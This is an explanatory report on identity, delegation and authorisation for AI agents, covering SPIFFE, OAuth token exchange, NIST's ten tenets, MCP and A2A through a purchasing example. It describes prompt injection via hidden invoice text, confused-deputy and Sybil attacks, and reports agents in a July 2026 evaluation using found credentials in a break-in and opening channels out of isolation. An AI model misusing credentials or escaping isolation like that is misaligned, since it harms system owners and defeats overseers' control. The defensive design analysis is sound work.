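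When the agent starts, it requests an identity from the SPIRE software on its machine. SPIRE checks the agent's features with the operating system or the cloud platform, a step called attestation. If they match the registration, SPIRE gives the agent a private key and a certificate, which is a signed statement of the agent's name. Nobody has to store a permanent password in a configuration file, where NIST says such secrets are often unprotected.

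To place an order, the agent presents the certificate to the supplier's system and proves with a signature that it holds the private key. A bearer token gives weaker protection because it works for anyone who has it. A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession fixes this by requiring a fresh signature with each request, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it.

The supplier's system checks that an issuer it trusts signed the certificate, that the name belongs to a customer, and that the certificate hasn't expired. The two firms must have exchanged their issuers' public keys beforehand, which is feasible in the federated setting. In the open setting, a purchasing agent that presents a correctly signed, unexpired certificate to an unfamiliar supplier shows only that an issuer unknown to the supplier gave it a name.

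OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "log in with" buttons, instead relies on an identity provider, which authenticates an account and issues a signed token. The token lists the provider, the account, the service meant to receive it and its expiry time. The supplier checks the signature against the provider's published key. Because SPIFFE identifies a running program and OpenID Connect identifies an account, a company could sensibly use SPIFFE for the agent instance and OpenID Connect for the employee it works for. Whether the employee has delegated authority to the agent is a separate question.

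SPIFFE certificates often last about an hour, and the agent gets a new one before the old one expires. Each renewal lets SPIRE check that the program still matches its registration. This addresses part of a risk that the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, calls "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change while its authorisation stays the same. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* lists it among several risks the group found when it tried to extend its framework to agents. But if a vendor replaces the model behind an online service, the program on the manufacturer's machine may not change, and SPIRE will then renew the certificate of an agent that behaves quite differently.

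Withdrawing a certificate is harder than issuing one. The engineer can delete the agent's registration so that it gets no further certificates, but if the supplier checks only the signature and the date, the current certificate keeps working until it expires. To prevent this, the supplier must consult a central service at every request, which takes time, and an outage at that service would stop legitimate agents as well. NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA finalised guidance for federal cloud systems that covers issuing, checking and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The report of NIST's May workshop still lists credential revocation as an area needing more attention.

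The supplier may also have opened an account for the purchasing agent. If nobody closes it, it becomes what Kantara calls an orphaned identity, which anyone who finds the credentials can use. The System for Cross-domain Identity Management, another standard on Booth and colleagues' list, can report a deletion from one system to another if both firms have connected to it.

### What a valid identity leaves open

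All these steps can work correctly while the agent does something harmful. If hidden text in an invoice causes the purchasing agent to redirect a payment, the agent still sends the request with its own key, from the right machine, running the registered software. Attestation checks whether the program matches its registration, not what the model has just read.

A valid certificate does not establish that an agent is competent or honest. An agent with one can still confuse the dispatch date with the arrival date, and a sales agent can sign a false claim about the supplier's stock. The signature would, however, help the manufacturer prove later that the supplier's agent made the claim.

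A working credential also does not show that its rightful holder is using it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used them in a break-in. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, cited by Biometric Update, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to run in isolation had set up a channel between themselves, and around 700 took part. Credentials that expired quickly and required a private key might have been less useful to them. But the agents also exploited software vulnerabilities, which better credentials would not have removed.

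A valid login doesn't show that the user wanted what the agent does. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of iProov is concerned about agents that log in with a valid passkey although nobody has verified what the user wanted done. iProov sells biometric checks, so it has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but the problem is real. For example, a supplier can confirm that an order for 10,000 valves came from a manufacturer's agent without learning whether anyone at the manufacturer wanted them.

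### NIST's ten tenets

NIST runs its agent identity project separately from its wider work on agent security. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues. They asked what information an agent's identity must contain, whether it should be permanent or change with each task, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organisation. They limited the first effort to agents within enterprises, where an organisation has more control, and left out external agents from untrusted sources. The manufacturer could therefore apply the guidance to its own purchasing agent, but would get little help with an unfamiliar sales agent on the web.

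NIST's concept paper drew about 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who leads the agency's digital identity programme. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID, a company that builds open-source identity software, wants an agent's identity to persist and to belong to an organisation, while its permissions last only for one task. An auditor could then follow the same purchasing agent for years, even as its permissions changed daily. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members include technology companies, financial institutions and security vendors, responded to a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents. It warned that people and agents expect finely detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing.

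Respondents to the concept paper disagreed about whether to adapt existing identity standards or replace them. Galluzzo says the larger camp favours adapting them, which is also NIST's position. In a comment below NIST's August post, a representative of Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation that runs it, including its administrators and the way it stores keys. Everyone who relies on the agent then relies on these too, and the dependencies accumulate as agents from different firms combine. This applies to the manufacturer, since the freight agent's signature is only as trustworthy as the freight firm's key storage. It is a weaker argument for replacing existing standards, because companies can already use short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials and many don't.

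On 27 October 2026, Booth, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten tenets together with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises their combined requirements:

- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for.
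- That identity leads back to whoever launched the agent.
- The agent's access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What an agent may do stays separate from what it decides to try.
- The agent's actions go into a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter.

The tenets are meant to work together. A "confused deputy" is a program with authority that someone without it tricks into acting for them, as with the false invoice sent to the purchasing agent. Giving the agent a unique identity would not stop that attack. According to Biometric Update, the defence combines delegation, least privilege (only the access the task needs), separate policies and deterministic access decisions. The payment service has to refuse the new account number under a fixed rule, even though it has identified the agent making the request. NIST leaves it to organisations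 to apply the tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions and the data and tools it can use.

Software can enforce most of this inside one company. Human involvement is the exception, because somebody has to decide which actions are important enough to require it. In its August post, NIST compared frequent approval requests to an attack in which a criminal floods a user with login prompts until the user accepts one. It also pointed to a risk in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. The protocol lets an agent ask its user for more information, so an agent could request a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning against such requests.

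NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet, and its August post describes some of the gaps. A company has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators for agents that can be tied to a user's identity, but this work is at an early stage. There may also be no standard for when an agent should ask a person for approval.

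The NCCoE has since widened its scope and plans demonstrations in enterprise and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide with example designs, build details and lessons from its laboratory. It is taking comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI). The demonstrations should establish whether commercial products can meet the tenets together, but they may not measure how many attacks the tenets prevent. For now, the case for the tenets rests on expert comment and long experience with stolen passwords and tokens in older systems.

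### Thousands of copies

The manufacturer might start 5,000 copies of its purchasing agent for one morning's tender, each running for a few minutes. Workload identity handles this scale fairly well, because cloud services already start and stop programs in such numbers and one registration can cover every copy. By default, though, all copies that match a registration share a name, so the supplier would know that the purchasing agent had acted but not which copy. To make each copy identifiable, the manufacturer would have to add an instance number and keep it in its logs.

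For a purchasing agent, SpruceID's persistent identity is compatible with NIST's advice that credentials should be as short-lived as the agents using them. The purchasing role keeps one name for years, each copy of the agent has its own number under that name, and each credential lasts a few minutes. Once a copy has finished, there is nothing left to revoke, so its record has to be kept afterward.

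Short-lived credentials limit damage less for AI agents than for human users. A copy of an agent that places one order a second can place 600 in the ten minutes before its credential expires, so the manufacturer still needs a spending limit. Copying an agent can also duplicate its private key, and others then cannot tell the two copies apart. Keeping the key in hardware that does not release it would prevent the key from being duplicated, but any program with access to that hardware could still use it to sign.

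### An agent on a private computer

The tender ran on machines the manufacturer controls. An employee's personal assistant on a home laptop is much harder to identify, because it often runs under the employee's own account. NIST notes that such an agent can impersonate its user and has all the user's access. It also notes that companies find it hard to keep a central register of local agents. It suggests running these agents in a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer) or in a hardened software shell that restricts what they can do.

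Those measures protect owners who want protection, but they do little to protect the supplier from a dishonest owner, who has full control of the computer and can change the agent, then report that it is unchanged. Special hardware can sign a statement of which software is running, but many devices lack it or do not use it for this purpose, so a supplier that requires it would turn away honest buyers. It may be more practical to ignore the software and identify the owner. The supplier can require a verified business account, payment in advance or a deposit.

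### One operator posing as many

A dishonest supplier could create 200 sales agents, each with its own key and a different trading name, and have them all quote high prices to the manufacturer's purchasing agent. The manufacturer would believe it had quotes from 200 competing suppliers. Security engineers call this a Sybil attack. Giving every agent a unique identity doesn't prevent it, because the supplier can generate 200 unique keys for free.

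Identity binding helps if the registry ties each agent to something hard to obtain in bulk. A registry could check company records and show that the same firm owns all 200 agents. The operator could still set up shell companies, though the cost would deter small frauds more than large ones. Checks on individuals also have flaws. Speakers on a panel covered by Biometric Update pointed out that people forge identity documents and that national databases suffer breaches. One of them, Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove, recommended binding a biometric to the account. This would make it harder to invent people, but an operator could still pay real people for the use of their names.

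Reputation systems also fail if an agent's name isn't tied to the operator responsible for it, because the operator can discard a name with a bad record and start again under a new one.

### Privacy and the power of registries

The more reliably an identifier leads back to its owner, the more it reveals about the owner's ordinary business. If the purchasing agent uses the same identifier everywhere, the manufacturer's suppliers can pool their records and work out what it is building. Similarly, a private person's agent might ask a clinic about a test and then a lawyer about a divorce, and a shared identifier could let anyone with both records link the two requests.

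OpenID Connect lets a provider give each service a different account number for the same user, so that two services can't match their records by number. They may still match them by delivery address, and the provider knows both numbers. Newer cryptographic credentials can let an agent prove that a registered company is responsible for it without naming the company. A registry would hold the name and release it after a serious complaint or under a court order. Companies could then still be traced when it is most needed, but the registry would be an attractive target for attackers, because one breach would expose every company in it.

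Chan and colleagues suggest a simpler limit. They think IDs are most warranted where an agent can have a large effect, for example by making financial transactions or contacting people. On that view, the purchasing agent needs an ID to sign a contract but not to read a public price list. Law or agreed standards would have to impose this limit, since a website that loses nothing by demanding an ID has little reason not to.

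Registry operators would also gain power over who can trade. If the large marketplaces accept only one registry, its operator could halt the manufacturer's purchasing by deleting an entry, perhaps without a hearing. An operator that also sells agents could delay its competitors' registrations. A government that ran the registry could learn which companies and citizens use agents, and for what.

The usual reply is to have several registries, with published grounds for removal and a right of appeal. The web works roughly like this, since browsers accept certificates from many issuers. But one careless issuer can endanger everyone. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, created false certificates for Google and other sites, and browsers trusted them until browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers. Issuers now record web certificates in public logs, where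 site owners can spot false ones.

Copying that remedy for agents would bring back the privacy problem, because a public log of every certificate would show competitors how many agents the manufacturer runs and when it starts them. A compromise would be to list deployers publicly and keep instances in each deployer's private records. The supplier could then confirm that the manufacturer is responsible for an order, but would need the manufacturer's cooperation or a court order to find out which instance placed it.

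## Passing authority from one agent to another

Authentication checks who is calling, and authorisation decides what the caller may do. A supplier can confirm that an order came from the manufacturer's purchasing agent and still not know whether the agent may spend $40,000 on valves. Delegation passes some of one party's authority to another. The manager lets the purchasing agent place orders, and the purchasing agent lets the freight agent read the delivery details of one order.

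*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens for delegating authority to an agent. An ID token identifies the user, as in an ordinary web login, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The user signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can specify what the agent may do and until when. A service that trusts the identity provider can then check that this user gave this agent this permission. South and colleagues compare this approach with putting a credit card number in an agent's prompt and asking it to stay within budget, which works only if the model follows the instruction. If a booking service stores the card and enforces a spending limit, the limit holds even when the model doesn't follow the instruction. The paper presents a design but does not test it.

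### How one agent gets a credential for the next

The proposal builds on OAuth, the protocol that lets a calendar app read a user's airline bookings without learning the airline password. An authorisation server issues the app an access token that covers only the bookings. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from 2020, describe how a program can trade one token for another. Suppose the manufacturer runs its own authorisation server and the freight agent needs the delivery details of one order:

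1. The manager logs in and lets the purchasing agent act for her. The server gives the agent a token for reading and placing orders.
2. The purchasing agent sends the server this token, a second token that identifies the freight agent, the address of the ordering system, and the permission it wants to pass on.
3. The server authenticates the purchasing agent, checks both tokens and applies the manufacturer's policy on what a freight agent may receive.
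4. If the policy allows it, the server issues a new token. This names the manager as the person represented and the freight agent as the one acting, and it carries an expiry time. In the standard's own example, the new token lasts one minute.
5. The purchasing agent hands the token to the freight agent, which presents it to the ordering system. The system checks the token and returns the delivery details.

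The permission in step 2 is usually a short label such as "read orders". With an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, the permission can include finer details, such as a particular order or amount.

In step 4, the server could instead issue a token that names only the manager. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the ordering system then cannot tell the freight agent from the manager. The standard lets whoever runs the server choose either kind of token. The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group with contributors from Google, IBM and Amazon, among others. Its guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), recommends delegation over impersonation for anything beyond simple tool calls, so that the logs show both parties.

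The exchange doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower than the old one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that a program may request and receive permissions that an earlier agent in the chain never held. Only the server's policy prevents this, so a server with a carelessly written policy can issue valid tokens that are too broad.

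### Why a longer chain is harder

If the freight agent hires a haulier's agent, the same delivery details have to pass through another exchange, which produces a new token. Jones and colleagues note that extending the old token does not normally extend the new one, and that cancelling the old one cancels the new one only if the system's builders arranged for it.

The history of the chain is also weak evidence. The standard has a field for the current actor in which earlier actors can be nested, so *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an alternative protocol, overstates the problem when it claims that token exchange keeps no record of the original chain. But servers don't have to fill in the field, and Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, observe that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain.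 The earlier actors are informational only, so the ordering system isn't meant to use them to decide whether to grant access.

Authority is harder to verify when the chain of agents extends beyond one company. Each firm has its own authorisation server, and one firm's systems can't verify another's tokens without a prior arrangement. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace the authority back to the person who gave it. The haulier's agent may therefore present a valid token to the supplier's systems but have no proof that anyone at the manufacturer agreed to its involvement.

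Even a perfect record of who passed authority along would not limit what each agent may do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that a token can list everyone in the chain without narrowing the authority they pass on.

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a prototype on a simulated insurance claim. A patient's agent passed a request through a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent, using the Agent2Agent messaging protocol. Every request carried its immediate sender's signature and a separate record of the authority inherited from earlier steps. The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including forged senders, replayed requests and altered amounts. Five of the 15 were variations on altering one field, so the ratio is weak evidence of how often such a system would stop a new attack.

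In the attack that succeeded, the researchers changed the grant from the patient's agent to the hospital's agent, adding permission to approve reimbursements. The component they were testing checked that the right participants appeared in the right order, but it did not compare each grant with the previous one. They tested this component alone, and in the full system an outsider could not have made the change without the key that protects the record.

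In a separate experiment, the hospital's agent had that key, which the participants used both to create and check the record. The agent raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000 and produced a new valid record, which the insurer's agent accepted. A record made with a shared key proves only that someone who holds the key wrote it. If the originator signs the limit with a private key that nobody else has, an intermediary can pass on the limit but can't rewrite it.

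The full set of checks took a median of about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time. A language model takes much longer than that to write a reply, so processing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle to such checks.

### The smallest grant in the chain

The rule missing from the failed test is that an agent's authority is the intersection of every grant above it. It may do only what all of those grants permit, up to the lowest limit among them, and until the earliest expiry. Suppose the three grants in the freight chain are:

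| Grant | Actions | Limit per booking | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to purchasing agent | Order parts, book freight, read orders | $8,000 | 17:00 |
| Purchasing agent to freight agent | Book freight, read orders | $2,000 | 15:00 |
| Freight agent to haulier's agent | Book freight, change delivery address | $3,000 | 18:00 |

Booking freight is the only action that appears in all three rows. The limit is the smallest of $8,000, $2,000 and $3,000, and the expiry is the earliest of 17:00, 15:00 and 18:00. So the haulier's agent can book freight for up to $2,000 until 15:00, even if its own grant allows more. It can't change the delivery address, because the freight agent never had that permission to give.

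A system can apply the rule when an agent creates a grant or when an agent uses one. *AgentCap* (2026), a proposed design, does both. It rejects the freight agent's attempt to pass on authority to spend $3,000 as malformed and issues no token. When an agent later presents a token, the verifier goes back up the chain and checks that each grant has a valid signature, fits inside its parent, and has not been withdrawn. The design also limits the length of chains. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes a separate expiry for each permission, so the freight agent's right to book could expire at noon while its right to read orders lasts until 15:00.

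In ordinary OAuth, only the authorisation server can narrow a token. If the freight agent wants to give the haulier less authority than it has, it must go back to the manufacturer's server. Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers and others described in 2014, let the holder add restrictions without asking anyone. *AIP* describes them as well suited to a single organisation where everyone who checks the tokens trusts everyone else, but this example involves three firms and a haulier.

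The intersection of permissions is harder to define when an agent serves several people at once. The OpenID Foundation's submission to NIST describes an agent in a chat channel whose twelve members have different permissions. If the agent can do only what all twelve are allowed to do, one trainee's limited permissions can make it nearly useless. If it can do whatever any member is allowed to do, the trainee can use it to read the director's files. Current frameworks have no standard way to express either choice.

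### Why intersection does not protect a budget

Suppose the purchasing agent has $5,000 for freight and starts three sub-agents to book different legs of the journey, each with a limit of $5,000. No sub-agent's limit exceeds the purchasing agent's, so the chain passes all the checks described so far, but together the sub-agents can spend $15,000. Intersection doesn't prevent this because it compares each grant only with its parent, while the amount left in a shared budget depends on what the other sub-agents have already spent.

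The purchasing agent could give each sub-agent a third of the money. That keeps the total within $5,000, but a sub-agent that needs $3,000 for a long leg will fail while the others have money left. A shared running total avoids this if the service that holds it checks the balance and reserves the money in a single step. Otherwise all three sub-agents can read "$5,000 left" at the same moment and go ahead.

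*Provable Authority* (2026) proposes such a reservation before any agent receives a payment credential. If the first sub-agent reserves $3,000, a request for $2,500 from the second fails because only $2,000 remains. The third can still reserve $1,800. If the first leg costs only $2,700, the service can return $300 to the budget. Banks have long done something similar with card limits. The proposal links the reservation to the chain of delegation, so a payment counts against each limit that applies to it.

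Every payment has to pass through the service that keeps the running total, so an outage there stops all payments. There may be no such service when payments span several companies. If the freight firm pays hauliers from its own account and invoices the manufacturer at the end of the month, the manufacturer's running total doesn't include those payments until the invoice arrives.

### After the manager withdraws permission

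Withdrawal takes effect only when the services that accept the credential stop accepting it. If that takes 10 minutes, an agent making 30 calls a minute can make 300 more calls. If each call can book freight for $2,000, the exposure is $600,000. A shared budget would cap this at, say, $5,000, but it would not stop the agent from using the calls to read confidential orders.

Delegation can lengthen the delay between withdrawing authority and the last token expiring. Suppose every token lasts 10 minutes and the server checks only the old token's signature and expiry date before exchanging it for a new one. Just before its token expires, the purchasing agent exchanges it for one that gives the freight agent another 10 minutes, and the freight agent later does the same for the haulier's agent. The last token then works for up to 30 minutes after the withdrawal, long enough for 900 calls. If no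 token may outlast the one it was exchanged for, all three expire within 10 minutes of the withdrawal.

Tokens in real use can last much longer. Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group found agents in production with tokens that lasted four months, long enough for about five million calls at the same rate. The group recommends that tokens for most operations expire within minutes. It also recommends a way to cut off a single agent immediately without locking out the person it works for.

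*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit cancellation, since an agent that has to renew every few minutes soon stops when the server refuses. The Coalition for Secure AI wants cancellation as well, and recommends that withdrawing one delegation should invalidate every delegation below it. *AgentCap* does this by checking every step of the chain for withdrawal each time the authority is used. Withdrawal then takes effect fastest, but each check depends on up-to-date information about every grant in the chain. A ten-minute delay may be acceptable for reading a price list, but a payment service has more reason to check each time, and a payment can usually wait for the answer.

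When a chain of delegation crosses company boundaries, the supplier must also agree to receive and act on the manufacturer's cancellations. Any lorries the agent has already booked stay booked after its credential is cancelled.

### The confused deputy

The false invoice made the purchasing agent a confused deputy. The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 account of a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory that held its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could name a file for its debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records. The user never had permission to change that file, but the compiler used its own permission to write to the file the user had named.

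The freight agent could make the same mistake. It can read the bookings of all the freight firm's customers, because it works for all of them. The supplier's sales agent asks about several shipments and slips in a competitor's booking number. If the booking system checks only whether the freight agent may read bookings, it hands over the competitor's details.

Delegated authority prevents this if the freight agent passes along the requester's authority and the booking system allows only what both the agent and the requester may do. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants each agent's own rights kept separate from those it exercises for others, with checks at every step and again at the final service. The separation fails if the agent can fall back on its own wider rights. The OpenID Foundation lists a version of this threat, in which an agent defaults to the most powerful credential available.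 Ordinary software, rather than the model, should choose the credential for each request.

Kasselman and colleagues go further, saying the model must never have access to credentials. Hidden text then can't trick it into revealing them. But the software around the model still attaches the right credential to whatever call the model picks, so hidden text can still trick the model into misusing its authority as a confused deputy.

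The false invoice is a harder case than the competitor's booking because the manager and her agent are both allowed to pay suppliers, so the payment falls within the permissions they share. The final service also has to check the details of the payment.

The Coalition for Secure AI works through an invoice agent that puts these controls together. The agent reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders, proposes payments and makes small ones by itself. Its own credentials let it read invoices and orders and make payments within strict limits, but not change supplier records. When an accounts clerk starts a session, the agent also gets a token that names the clerk and covers only certain cost centres. An example rule for the payment service then allows a payment only if all of the following hold:

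- The caller has the invoice agent's role, and the user is an accounts-payable analyst.
- The amount is at most 5,000.
- The supplier is on the approved list.
- A risk score is below 70.

The case is hypothetical, and its rule leaves two gaps. The rule limits each payment but not the total, so ten payments of 5,000 would all pass. It also checks the supplier but not the bank account, so the false invoice would pass unless the payment service took the account number from the supplier register. The combination that works is to limit the agent's delegated authority to what the requester may do, keep the agent's own rights too narrow to go beyond that, and apply a fixed check of the amount and recipient against records the attacker can't edit.

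### What exists and what is still on paper

Many of the mechanisms for passing authority a single step are in use, but most of those for long chains are not. Several authors have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to carry a chain of actors, which differ in how much of the chain they disclose and whether they make it verifiable. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different types of token. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) builds on transaction tokens, which carry the context of one transaction from service to service. It specifies a field that identifies the agent and uses an existing field to identify the agent's principal.

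| Part | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth access tokens | Widely deployed |
| OAuth token exchange | Published standard; Agent2Agent supports it, according to *AIP* |
| Transaction tokens | Draft, not yet widely implemented according to the OpenID Foundation |
| Agent authentication built from existing standards | An IETF working group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version |
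| Common rules for chains of actors | Individual drafts by Prasad and colleagues, McGuinness and Raut |
| Delegation token signed by the user | Proposed by South and colleagues |
| Agent tokens that can only narrow | Proposed, for instance in *AgentCap* |
| Budget reservation across a chain of delegation | Proposed in *Provable Authority* |

An individual draft needs only its author's agreement, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. The manufacturer can therefore use token exchange between its own systems today, but building a purchasing platform around any one of the chain formats would be risky. The manufacturer can compute the intersection in its own authorisation server without waiting for a standard, as long as every exchange goes through that server.

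### When human approval adds judgement

Many of these designs leave the decision to a person when no rule covers an action well. South and colleagues suggest fixed policies for routine cases and a request to the user for rare or sensitive ones. This works when the person has information the software lacks. If the purchasing agent tries to order 10,000 valves, the manager may know that the plant is about to close a production line. If a supplier's account number has changed, she can call the supplier to check.

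Human approval is a much weaker check when requests are frequent. If an agent places 300 orders a day and one person must approve them all, spending a minute on each takes five hours. Spending ten seconds on each takes 50 minutes, but that is only enough time to notice little more than whether the supplier's name looks familiar. If the person reviews only new bank accounts and orders above $5,000, there may be six requests a day, which leaves time to spend ten minutes on each.

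The OpenID Foundation says that users who face hundreds or thousands of requests approve them by reflex, and recommends that people instead set policies in advance for the authorisation layer to enforce. The concern is plausible and matches warnings from NIST and from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, but none of them measured how quickly people become careless when approving agents' actions. South and colleagues support the point with a paper on alert fatigue in security operations centres, where staff do related but different work. This evidence doesn't show whether a manager stays attentive for ten requests a day or fifty. A company could test its own staff by occasionally inserting a request they should refuse.

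If an agent writes the summary on a manager's approval screen, hidden text in an invoice can influence what she reads, and she may approve a "routine payment" to an attacker. The payment service should therefore show her the recipient and amount itself, through a channel the agent doesn't control. Her approval should apply only to that transaction. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this by recording the user's consent in a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, so the signature no longer matches if the amount changes.

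With an advance policy, a manager uses her judgement when she writes the policy instead of when each order comes up. This gives her more time to think, but she has to foresee cases rather than look at an actual one, and any error in the policy applies to every later order.

### What the credential permits and what the manager meant

Kasselman and colleagues call the task an agent receives its "mission". The manager might write, "Get the valves here by Friday, and don't overspend on transport." Before the agent can request a token, a person or program must translate this mission into specific permissions, such as booking freight for one order for up to $2,000. That translation is out of scope for their draft.

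South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft the rules and the user check them. In their example, a user asks for access to the folders of one project but not financial folders. The model writes a policy that lists the folders, and the user corrects and approves it. Ordinary software then enforces the approved policy, so a later prompt injection can't widen it.

South and colleagues also describe several ways this can go wrong. The user may overlook a mistake in a long policy, or hostile text may reach the model that writes it. A policy can also become outdated, for example when someone adds a folder that the user would have excluded. They recommend restricting resources, such as files and accounts, more than tasks, because resources are easier to list. Software can check a rule that gives the purchasing agent no access to payroll, but a rule that the agent must "negotiate fairly"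 leaves it nothing definite to check.

The problem recurs each time an agent passes the work on. South and colleagues propose that the receiving agent reply with its own structured interpretation of the permissions, which the user or the first agent approves and logs. The freight agent might answer, "Read delivery details for this order; book one lorry, up to $2,000, until 15:00." The manager or the purchasing agent could then notice that the Friday deadline is missing. Even if the interpretation is correct, the manufacturer still relies on the freight firm to enforce it in the firm's own systems, as South and colleagues acknowledge.

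Permissions that are each correct can also be unsafe in combination. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that lets an agent read documents and send e-mail but doesn't stop it from e-mailing a confidential document to an outsider. Tracking where data came from, as CaMeL does, can block this within a single system.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the result of a long delegation chain as an action that is authenticated but detached from the meaning of the original authorisation. For example, the haulier's agent could book a lorry to arrive at 23:00 on Friday, when the factory gate is locked, without invalidating any signature or exceeding any limit. According to the review, it is still unsettled how to state a task precisely enough for a machine and clearly enough for the user to understand. The manufacturer can at least add the gate's opening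 hours to the booking rules, but it will probably not notice that they are missing until a lorry has been turned away.

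## Rules for communication between agents

A credential can cap the price of a freight booking, but the haulier's agent still needs a message with the factory gate's opening hours. A communication protocol is a set of rules for how one program finds another, connects to it, and words its requests and replies.

The two most important protocols here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools such as a stock database or a payment service, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects an agent to another agent. One aim stated in Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is to let agents work together without access to each other's internal state, which suits firms that want to trade without opening their systems. The purchasing agent could use MCP to check the manufacturer's own stock and A2A to order from the supplier's sales agent. The division isn't strict, since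 the supplier could also offer "place order" as an MCP tool and run an agent behind it.

MCP and A2A were each started by a single company and later transferred to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects with money from member companies. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Google released A2A on 9 April 2025 (Bhagwat, 2026, *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*), and the Linux Foundation has hosted it since June of that year (Tyk, *A2A protocol*). A2A reached version 1.0 in 2026, and MCP's current version dates from 28 July 2026.

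### An order from discovery to action

Suppose the manufacturer needs 400 valves. Its purchasing agent first has to find the supplier's sales agent. Under A2A, it does this by fetching an "agent card", a file at a fixed address on the supplier's website. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists what a card must contain, including the agent's name, a description, its skills and the addresses where it accepts messages. A card can be valid without naming the company that provides the agent, listing the login methods the agent accepts or carrying a digital signature.

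The Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". An intruder on the supplier's website could replace the address in the card, and the purchasing agent would then send its orders to the intruder. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* reports that version 1.0 specifies how to verify a card's signature. The signature helps only if the manufacturer already knows the supplier's key and refuses unsigned cards, because an intruder could otherwise leave the signature off.

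A2A 1.0 lets agents connect over mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional for MCP tools. In implementations that adopt it, the agent's software must name the server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server.

This rule prevents anyone who receives an agent's token for one service from using it at another. For example, the purchasing agent may also use a price-comparison tool run by a stranger. If the manufacturer's ordering system accepted any token from the right issuer, the stranger could place orders with the token the agent had sent to the comparison tool. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, writes that the rule is not new but that many people still omit it.

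The July version also addresses a risk for agents that use several authorisation servers. Such an agent could receive a login code from an honest server and send it to a hostile one. The agent's software must now compare the name of the server that answered with the name it recorded at the start of the login. But the July version only recommends that servers include their name, so the software will still let some logins through unchecked.

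Once connected, the purchasing agent sends an order, perhaps in this form:

```
{
  "order_number": "PO-4471",
  "part": "valve-20mm",
  "quantity": 400,
  "unit_price_usd": 38.50,
  "deadline": "2026-11-20",
  "notes": "Call the gatehouse before unloading."
}
```

The supplier's software checks the form of the message, the sales agent's model interprets it, and the supplier's stock system reserves the valves. Each step can fail on its own. For example, if the supplier's confirmation gets lost, the purchasing agent may send the order again, and the supplier may ship the order twice, for a total of 800 valves. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that MCP does not enforce protection against such repeats. Message numbers don't reliably reveal them either, because when a tool asks for missing information, MCP has the agent's software send its request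 again under a new number. The stock system should recognise the order number and refuse to process the same order twice.

### What the protocols demand and what they leave open

In protocol documents, "must" and "should" have fixed meanings. Software that ignores a "must" does not conform to the protocol, but a developer may depart from a "should" for a good reason.

| Rule | Protocol | Force |
|---|---|---|
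| Follow the authorisation rules for connections over the web | MCP | Should |
| Reject tokens issued for another server | MCP | Must, where authorisation is in use |
| Check the inputs to a tool | MCP | Must, for the server |
| Check a tool's structured results against their declared format | MCP | Should, for the agent's software |
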